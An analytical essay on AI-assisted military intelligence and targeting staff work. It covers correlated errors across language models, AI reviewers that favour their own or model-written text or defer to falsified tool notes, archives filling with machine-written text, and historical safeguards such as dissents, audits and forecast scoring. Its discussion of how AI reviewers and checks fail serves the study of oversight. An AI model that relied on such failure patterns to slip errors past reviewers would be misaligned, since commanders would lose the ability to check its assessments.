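A commander who gets a false report that an engineer approved a bridge needs a way to discover the error before his tanks reach it. In Vietnam, corrections usually came from outside the chain of command that had made the error. Samuel Adams found evidence in captured documents that there were more enemy fighters than reported. A journalist asked whether refugees explained the growth in the "secure" population. The CIA had its own analysts, and the Pentagon paid researchers to check the advisers' ratings in the field. In January 1968 the Tet Offensive showed the American public that the enemy was far from collapse.

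None of these checks was very reliable. The captured documents may have contained inflated figures, and the CIA gave way in the 1967 dispute over enemy strength. But their faults differed from the command's. A Viet Cong official who padded his recruitment figures, for example, had no reason to keep the total under Westmoreland's 300,000.

### What three checks are worth

Suppose a rival agency, a reporter and a field visit each have a 33 percent chance of catching an error. If the three checks are independent, all of them miss it with probability 0.67³, or about 30 percent, so together they catch about 70 percent of errors. If they all catch the same errors, together they catch only 33 percent.

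In an intermediate case, half of all errors lie in a shared blind spot and each check independently catches 66 percent of the rest. The last column of the table assumes that 30 percent of assessments contain a serious error and that the checks raise no false alarms:

| Three checks that each catch 33% of errors | Errors caught | Chance of an error when no check objects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 11% |
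| Half of errors in a shared blind spot | 48% | 18% |
| Completely shared blind spot | 33% | 22% |

A commander who wrongly believes his checks are independent will therefore think an unchallenged assessment is about twice as safe as it is. In the middle row, even a hundred more checks of the same kind could catch at most 50 percent of errors.

Agreement between reports can also mislead a commander. If two independent reports each make it 80 percent likely that the enemy holds a village, and he had no view beforehand, he should multiply the odds (4 to 1 and 4 to 1) to get 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If both reports repeat one radio intercept, the probability is still 80 percent. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) calls this an echo chamber. It argues that a good formula for combining dependent reports is very hard to devise, so the recipient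 needs to know where each report came from.

### How AI can merge the checks

Suppose a patrol leader radios that the bridge deck sagged but held his truck. An LLM logs this as "bridge passable". A vision model labels a drone image of the bridge as intact, and software combines the log entry and the label into a green symbol on the operational picture. Another LLM writes an assessment that cites the patrol and the drone as two sources in agreement. A reviewing LLM checks the assessment against the log and the symbol and approves it because they match.

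The reviewer's check could have caught a misquotation of the log. But the sagging deck was omitted at the first step, so nothing in the reviewer's input could reveal the error. An officer reviewing the same documents would also have missed it unless he called the patrol leader.

Parts of this chain already exist. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief, said that LLMs can take in thousands of detections from vision models and find patterns in them over time. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who refuses to see any product that the staff haven't run through AI at least once. The rule is meant to make them learn the technology, but it may leave the official with no assessment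 from that team that AI didn't influence.

Merging reports can also remove a disagreement that would have prompted somebody to check. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of models on military decisions, found that models given contradictory intelligence tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction.

### When different models make the same mistake

A second model can restore some independence if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. But the more accurate models had more errors in common, even when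 they came from different companies.

A majority vote among AI models isn't necessarily more accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

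Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2 percent). Correlations between pairs of models had predicted less than half as many, so a staff that compared its models only in pairs would underestimate the risk of all of them failing together. The count is small, though, and mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these failures.

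Copies of one model can look more independent than they are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of 30 agents on rough numerical estimates, with all agents in a team running the same small model. Combining a team's answers typically reduced the error by 1 to 2 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent if the errors had been unbiased and independent. The agents' answers varied at random, but around the same wrong value. An officer who saw 30 different estimates of enemy strength might easily conclude from the spread that the true figure lay somewhere in the middle.

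Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than answering multiple-choice questions is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

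The 0.77 correlation between the models' errors probably overstates how much bias they share. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two unbiased forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models overestimated the chance of the event, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of shared bias.

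Mixing models can still be worthwhile. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two instances of one model failed together on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. The tendency to fail together was weaker between two different models in all six comparisons, but choosing models from different companies made no further detectable difference. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study cited there, combining models improved reliability by less than half of what would be expected if they failed independently. A staff therefore can't assume that models from different suppliers fail independently. It has to measure how often its models fail together, and measure again when a supplier updates one of them.

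### AI reviewers and AI-written work

A model that reviews an assessment may share its author's errors and style. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models did. Hiding who wrote the answers removed only about 8 percent of this bias.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four older open model families judge each other's answers in 9,312 comparisons. A family's answers got 3 to 8 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent. The judges may therefore favour these answers more because the text is familiar than because it comes from their own family.

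If so, using another company's model as the reviewer may not solve the problem. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a study in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. It found no detectable preference for a model's own text, though the data couldn't rule out one of up to about 4 percentage points. But the models shared a preference for model-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. Product descriptions are meant to be attractive, so this doesn't show that models would believe a smooth AI summary over a patrol leader's awkward log, but it is a reason to test whether they would.

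An AI judge can also approve an error without favouring the model that made it, because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that using a model's answers as the standard made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the same provider as the judge.

AI reviewers may also defer to other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested 11 model configurations on reviewing program code for security flaws. They also gave the models notes from an analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that the check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

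If staff work shows the same pattern, a reviewer will scrutinize a false "route mined" more closely than a false "route cleared", although the second could get a convoy killed. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably reduce this deference to assurances. Checking each note in a separate step raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model. The gain for another model was smaller and could have been due to chance. Separate checks would be harder to use in a headquarters, because a model can't inspect a road the way it can inspect the code that a note describes.

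### When the archive fills with machine-written text

A headquarters that files its AI summaries will later search them for evidence. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are. A model answered each question ten times from a set of web pages. They then had the model expand one or more answers into articles, added these to the sources or replaced original pages with them, and repeated the process. In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time, which didn't happen when they left the sources unchanged. A single model-written page could start this convergence because the model cited its own text disproportionately often.

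These questions had no single right answer, so convergence wasn't necessarily an error. But if a staff asked what an enemy general intended, the same process could reduce several real possibilities to one. An officer who searched the archive for a second opinion would then find dozens of documents that agreed and might not realize they all came from one early guess.

Ordinary accuracy tests may not detect this loss of variety. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) gradually added AI-written articles to a collection of web pages until these made up two thirds of the collection. By then about 80 percent of the top search results were AI-written, yet answer accuracy stayed close to its original 68 percent. This is unsurprising, because the AI had compiled its articles from the original pages, and its articles contained the right answer more often. The experiment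 shows that a staff could depend mostly on machine-written sources while its accuracy figures looked normal.

Training new models on such an archive could also remove rare events from later reports, as a 2024 study summarized in *Context Collapse* (2026) found. If 2 percent of reports describe an unusual kind of ambush, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. A model trained only on a sample without these reports will not learn about the ambush and will be unlikely to describe it in the reports used to train the next model.

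How much damage training on synthetic data does depends on whether developers keep the original data. According to work cited in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), models degrade without limit if synthetic data replaces the real data in every round, but only to a limited extent if developers keep the old data and add to it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of large-scale training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily make a model worse. An army that keeps its original patrol reports therefore has a good defence against this degradation, but that defence will be harder to preserve once an LLM also drafts the reports.

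### One supplier and fewer people who can check

According to CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", Anthropic. He told reporters in September that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since its maker might have fallen behind, according to Vincent. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither popularity nor speed is evidence that a model's assessments are accurate. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) still thought it was unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

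Having several suppliers protects the staff if one of them withdraws or falls behind. It does less to make the models' assessments independent, because models inside Maven depend on the data that Palantir's platform gives them. If the platform has no link to the database that holds an analyst's note about a school, switching models won't reveal the note.

Changing suppliers can also make old assessments harder to investigate. Investigators reviewing an assessment that Claude wrote in March might want to run the same question again with the sources in a different order. If the department no longer has access to that version of Claude, they can study only the records it left.

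Staff can check an AI assessment manually only if they know how. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, as saying that before such software, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Automating most of the gathering could leave them much more time for judgment. But handling sources every day may also have taught analysts which ones to distrust. Drinkall warns that reliance on these systems could erode officers' critical skills. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured such a loss in a military staff.

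Turnover could remove a staff's skill in the manual method even if no individual forgets it. Suppose a third of the staff leaves each year and the replacements learn only the software. After three years, about 30 percent of the staff would still know the manual method. A staff that keeps the skill may still be too small to check every target. Twenty people each working 12 hours could manually check 240 targets a day at an hour per target, which is less than a quarter of a list of 1,000.

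### Whether more sensors solve the problem

Modern headquarters can also observe conditions directly far more often than Westmoreland's could. Drones and satellites can photograph a bridge every day, and outsiders used video to disprove Russian claims about Kupiansk. Stored recordings are especially useful because they let an officer review evidence from before the AI's first summary. If the army had kept a recording of the patrol leader's radio call, anyone could replay it and hear that the deck had sagged.

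This is a good reply when an assessment makes a specific claim about something visible. In 2022 a satellite company's technology chief told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. But an officer can check whether a particular wall exists with one image and a few minutes.

Omissions are harder to find, because the assessment doesn't show the officer where to look. He could have another model search the images, but it might miss the same camouflaged launcher. Counting the data feeds can mislead him for the same reason. If one vision model labels both the satellite and the drone images, a net that fools it in one may well fool it in the other. Images also help only if somebody compares them with the file, and apparently nobody did at Minab.

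Storing more material can also make a particular fact harder to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave leading models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents. Each model first received only the documents that contained the answer, then those documents mixed with irrelevant ones. With the irrelevant documents added, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points across the six models, and each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7 times as much. Sánchez cautions that some of his conclusions depend on how he graded the answers. Storing the documents is still better than discarding them, which would make the fact impossible to recover.

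### Judgments without a prompt answer

Sensors help least with conditions that nobody can photograph:

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bridge standing? | A new image | Hours |
| Will it hold a tank? | An engineer's inspection | Hours or days |
| Will the enemy attack on Thursday? | What happens on Thursday | Days, if the warning doesn't change the outcome |
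| Will enemy troops keep fighting? | Their conduct in a hard battle | Weeks or months |
| Who controls the village? | What residents do when the soldiers leave | Months or years |

The staff may be assessing an enemy general's intent before the general has decided what to do. A single outcome also can't show whether a 70 percent forecast was reasonable. If a system gives a 70 percent chance to attacks that happen half the time, a tester would need about 40 comparable forecasts to have a good chance of noticing the error. At one forecast a week, collecting them would take about nine months, and the Pentagon may have changed the model by then.

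A record of forecasts is still worth keeping, preferably alongside forecasts by people who haven't seen the AI's answer. In Spiro's study, the combined forecasts of human participants had about half the squared error of the best model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people could update their forecasts as news came in and because the models are now old. Spiro also found no clear sign that human forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT appeared, although he had too few questions to rule out a modest effect.

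Desertions and surrenders give some evidence of morale, but they need interpreting. An accurate count of deserters would not have corrected Adams's first, hopeful reading of Viet Cong morale, because his error was in estimating the size of the force they were leaving.

Aerial surveillance may not show who has political control of a hamlet. A hamlet may have no attacks because the government protects it, or because the insurgents run it and have no one there to attack. Drone footage would show people walking to market in both cases. Asking residents might help, but those who fear reprisals have as much reason to keep quiet with an AI interpreter as villagers had with an American adviser in 1967.

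## Which earlier safeguards would work on AI staff systems

Armies and intelligence agencies responded to many of their failures by changing forms, procedures or training, but they rarely tested whether the changes helped. The best trials of similar safeguards often come from medicine, forecasting and public administration, so their results need some adapting before they apply to a headquarters.

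### Factual questions in place of grades

The redesign of the Hamlet Evaluation System was one of the more successful changes. Dell and Querubin found no sign that advisers manipulated the grades after 1969, when a central computer began grading hamlets by applying classified tables to advisers' factual answers.

But the new grade was harder to understand, because an adviser who thought a C was wrong couldn't find out which answers had produced it. It also didn't stop planners from reading too much into a single letter.

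An army could copy the useful part by asking patrols for facts, such as the weight of the heaviest truck that crossed a bridge that day, and leaving the rating to somebody with no stake in it. If an LLM does the rating, though, the scoring is harder to keep secret, because a company commander with access to the same model can test his report before filing it. If the model's ratings of the same facts vary with their wording, with a standard deviation of 0.3 of a grade, an officer who writes ten drafts and files the highest-scoring one will gain an average of 0.46 of a grade without writing anything false. Fixed questions with numerical answers would prevent most of this, but they would leave no room to report problems nobody had thought to ask about, such as a sagging bridge deck.

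### A second type of sensor

American missile warning relies on satellites that detect the heat of a launch and ground radars that later detect the missiles in flight. Officers look for confirmation from both before they treat an attack as real. This practice, called dual phenomenology, helped them dismiss the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. After the 1979 warning, in which training data had reached the live displays, the Air Force built a separate site for testing software.

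If each type of sensor gives one false alarm a year at a random time, two false alarms will fall within ten minutes of each other about once in 26,000 years. But if a fault in shared software triggers both displays once in 50 years, false confirmations will occur about that often. Nearly all the risk then comes from the shared software, so better sensors would hardly reduce it.

Requiring two detections takes time, because the radars detect a missile only when it is well into a flight of about half an hour. It can also miss real attacks. If each type of sensor independently detects 95 percent of attacks, both will detect only about 90 percent.

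Requiring confirmation from a second source should work for AI staff systems if that source is of a different kind and reaches the officer by another route. Radio traffic from a suspected headquarters could confirm a satellite image of the building, but a drone image labelled by the same vision model as the satellite image would add much less.

### Manual practice and certification

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify aircraft and fire automatically, but the two services trained their crews differently. Kahn and colleagues, who compared the systems, write that the Army relied on rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify a radar track, and they could do it manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty, and told crews to send as many aircraft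 as possible towards a contact that didn't respond.

This approach can fail when time is short. Under the manual, if the correct response still hadn't come by then, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so a crew that distrusted its equipment could launch the same missile as one that trusted it blindly.

The shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 are too few to show which service had the better approach, and ships and land batteries face different threats, which makes the two hard to compare. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so some of the Navy's caution may have been a response to that shootdown.

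A staff could keep its manual skills by writing some assessments without AI. If a manual assessment takes ten times as long as an AI-assisted one, writing one in 20 by hand adds 45 percent to the workload. That is a heavy burden for a staff at war but probably manageable in peacetime.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and their civilian cases suggest that these standards need updating when the software changes. Boeing added a flight-control program to its 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots. In two crashes that killed 346 people, and in a near miss, pilots didn't respond as the company had assumed. In 2023, Tesla sent new controls and alerts to two million cars to keep drivers attentive, but gave drivers only an optional text summary and no training. American regulators opened an investigation into that update four months later.

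Airline pilots usually fly one type of aircraft because retraining is expensive, but Maven users who build applications can reportedly choose among models. A certificate earned with Claude would be weak evidence that an officer could spot Grok's mistakes.

Training that includes the machine's mistakes seems to help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen it fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training didn't reliably stop them from following wrong advice. An army could run a similar exercise with each new model, using old cases whose outcomes the instructors know.

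### Dissents that stay attached

American national intelligence estimates have long allowed agencies to record a dissent. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq included two that proved correct. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence for an active nuclear weapons programme wasn't compelling, and the Energy Department doubted that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

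Recording the dissents took almost no effort and preserved them for later investigators, but it had little effect on the decision to go to war. The public version of the estimate omitted the State Department's dissent and, on the dispute over the tubes, said only that some specialists disagreed. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the classified version.

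Software could preserve dissent better than a footnote does. An administrator could set it to attach a signed dissent to every shorter version of an assessment, including the one-page briefing, and to log any removal. The dissent should come from a person or a separate analysis, not from a model prompted to object. Too many dissents would clutter the assessment, so a staff might limit each section to one.

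### Analytic standards and competing hypotheses

In 1951 American agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by the phrase they had agreed on, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent.

The intelligence agencies' current standards, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, tie words of probability to numbers. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99. The standards also require analysts to describe their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. An LLM should be able to follow such rules quite consistently, and a simple program could flag any forecast without an approved term. But a model can correctly use "likely" for every forecast to which it assigns a 70 percent probability and still be wrong half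 the time.

Agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for reasoning about evidence. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. He favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. He sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, such as enemy trucks moving at night, because it can't help him choose between them.

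Heuer's method did poorly in an experiment by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They gave 50 intelligence analysts an invented problem and asked for the probabilities of several hypotheses, exactly one of which had to be true. Half had recently learned the method and used it. Their probabilities came no closer to adding up to 100 percent than the other group's, and were slightly less accurate. Experienced users might do better on real problems, but the result gives a headquarters no reason to trust an assessment because it comes with a table of hypotheses, which an LLM can produce in seconds.

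Correcting the numbers afterward worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, then averaged those of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. One simple way to adjust four estimates of 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent is to divide each by their total of 140 percent, which gives about 36, 29, 21 and 14 percent. A staff can adjust a model's answers the same way. Averaging the answers of several copies of a model would help less than averaging those of several analysts, because the copies share many errors.

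### Scoring forecasts

A staff can also give forecasters a reason to state their real confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast that the enemy will attack | Score if he attacks | Score if he doesn't | Expected score if the forecaster believes 60% |
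|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If the staff scores forecasts by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes an attack is 60 percent likely expects his best score when he reports 60 percent. A rule that gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe is called a proper scoring rule. If the staff used the plain difference instead, his average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60 percent but only 0.40 for reporting 100 percent, so the rule would reward false certainty.

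A real intelligence organization can score its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found them well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Scoring required analysts to give numbers and someone to decide later what had happened, which takes work and can be embarrassing. The results also show that human analysts can set a high standard for an AI system to meet.

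Developers can build the rule directly into a learned system's training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) rewarded models for correct answers and subtracted a Brier penalty based on their stated confidence. The models became better calibrated without losing accuracy. The questions had known answers, but a staff would have few such answers about an enemy general's intentions.

Scores also have to be compared on the same questions. A system that forecasts only rare events and always gives them a 2 percent chance will score about 0.02 if 2 percent of them happen, which looks far better than the 0.24 of an honest forecaster predicting events with nearly even odds.

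### Keeping the local report

Ben Connable, whose RAND study criticized the aggregated figures from Vietnam and Afghanistan, proposed instead that commanders at each level write an assessment in their own words. The reports from below would stay attached to it as it moved up, so a general who doubted a summary of conditions in one valley could read what the battalion there had written.

Having each battalion write its own report preserves the local context that a central score removes, but it also brings back the long narratives that few commanders read in the 1960s. If 40 battalions each write five pages a month, the general gets 200 pages of reports that are hard to compare.

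AI probably improves Connable's proposal more than it improves any other remedy here. A model can search 200 pages for every mention of a bridge and link each sentence of its summary to the original. Most participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues never opened a link, so a headquarters could require somebody to open the reports behind the two or three claims on which a decision depends. This might take ten minutes.

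### Writing down an estimate first

An officer who records his own estimate before he sees the AI's answer can't later mistake the machine's view for his own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, in an experiment where 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these methods, taken as a group, than when they were simply shown an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a commander who asks his staff which interface they like may remove the one that helps them more.

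*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, is less encouraging because it suggests that committing to an answer makes people stick to it. Radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

The gain therefore depends on what happens after a disagreement. If an officer is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 85 percent and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 36 percent of questions and both be wrong on 4.5 percent. If a third person resolves every disagreement correctly, errors fall from the AI's 15 percent to 4.5 percent. If the officer always insists on his own answer, errors rise to 30 percent.

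### Audits and separate teams

Assessments are best checked in the field, and checking only a sample keeps the cost down. Two large trials show that audits can change what people do. In one, covering over 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, Benjamin Olken (2007) found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 percent cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate their actual cost.

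In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. When auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and others rechecked some of their readings, the auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. An army that lets a software supplier or programme office choose who audits its AI system should expect similar false reports.

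Fear of an audit may make officers report more honestly, but a model has no such fear, so the purpose of auditing it is to measure its error rate. If 10 percent of its claims are wrong, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include an error. If 2 percent are wrong, the chance is only 64 percent. A sample of 50 with no errors is therefore still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6 percent. Auditors can reach friendly villages more easily than contested ones, so their sample will tend to miss the places where assessments are hardest.

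A separate team can work on the same question without visiting the field. The CIA tried a version of this in 1976, when it let outside experts, later known as Team B, review the evidence on Soviet forces. The organizers chose people who already thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union, so the team's conclusion was predictable even though its members came from outside the agency. The team expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235.

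For a fairer comparison, a headquarters could choose questions at random and have a few officers write their own assessments from the raw reports before seeing the AI's. This would double the work on each question, so the headquarters might do it for one assessment in 20. Those officers would also get the manual practice that their colleagues are losing.

### What American policy requires

Pentagon policy has been stricter about weapons than about the assessments that lead to their use. The main document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The first version dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

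Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the omission to a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person makes the final decision. By then, they write, the system has already shaped the options. Their argument is largely right about summaries and staff estimates, but less clear for targeting software. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to operators, so a lawyer could argue that it covers some software connected to a weapon.

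Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement that relies on AI-generated targets, and to require careful human review of each target at every stage. They would also preserve the models' reasoning traces and conduct legal reviews of the software. Saved traces would help investigators, although they don't fully record what determined a model's answer. A 2026 defence law already calls for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend more testing before the framework is ready.

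On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also called for standard testing methods and a training curriculum within 120 days, and for an AI test range if funds allowed. It keeps commanders accountable for lawful use but doesn't explicitly require the directive to cover decision aids. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

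The order also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had listed finished intelligence produced solely by AI as a high-impact use, which required extra safeguards. The replacement policies may restore some of these safeguards, but outsiders can't easily tell because they could be in a classified annex.

In April the Pentagon also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revision calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, adds that the revision warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The Pentagon says a human is always "in the loop"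 for critical decisions, but that would be true even if the human only hurriedly approved a target list.

Congress was considering a stronger rule. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would have forbidden using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it didn't define. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under Biden, told NOTUS that he worried less about its revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He favoured a law that made humans central to decisions about force.

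Existing guidelines have had a mixed effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least the first steps to follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. A more general problem is that the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

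The Pentagon has written stricter rules for AI-generated software. Since 8 September, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified input, review it as rigorously as human code and record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. People must approve changes that affect safety or security. Under the same rules, military staff would treat an AI-written paragraph about a bridge as unverified until an officer had compared it with the patrol log. Code is easier to check than such a paragraph, because developers can run it before relying on it.

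### Where the delay is worth it

Defense Secretary Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of the Pentagon adopting AI too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. Commanders face a similar choice between speed and safety with each check.

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows that AI can save work without weakening the result. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to either that procedure or one in which AI sorted the scans by risk, so that most got one reader and the riskiest got two. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI-supported group and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. Hospitals can confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy, and the system had a track record on similar scans. Most staff assessments have neither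 advantage, but the trial supports spending more human time on some cases than on others.

For targets, the choice should depend partly on how soon they will move. In this example, 2 percent of the files are wrong, a 15-minute check catches half of those, and a mobile launcher has an even chance of leaving within an hour:

| Per 100 proposed strikes | Fixed buildings | Mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|
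| Wrong strikes prevented by the check | 1 | 1 |
| Correct targets lost during the check | 0 | About 16 |

For launchers, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least 16 times as bad as letting a launcher escape. Hitting a bus full of people could be that bad, but a commander whose own troops are under missile fire might reasonably disagree. For buildings, the check takes working time but doesn't let any targets escape. Checking 1,000 buildings would take 250 hours, slightly more than a cell of 20 people can work in a day of 12-hour shifts.

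Much of that work can happen before a war starts. Since 2017, satellite images had shown the wall between the school in Minab and the military compound, so a planner could have spent his 15 minutes on that file at any time in the nine years before the strike.
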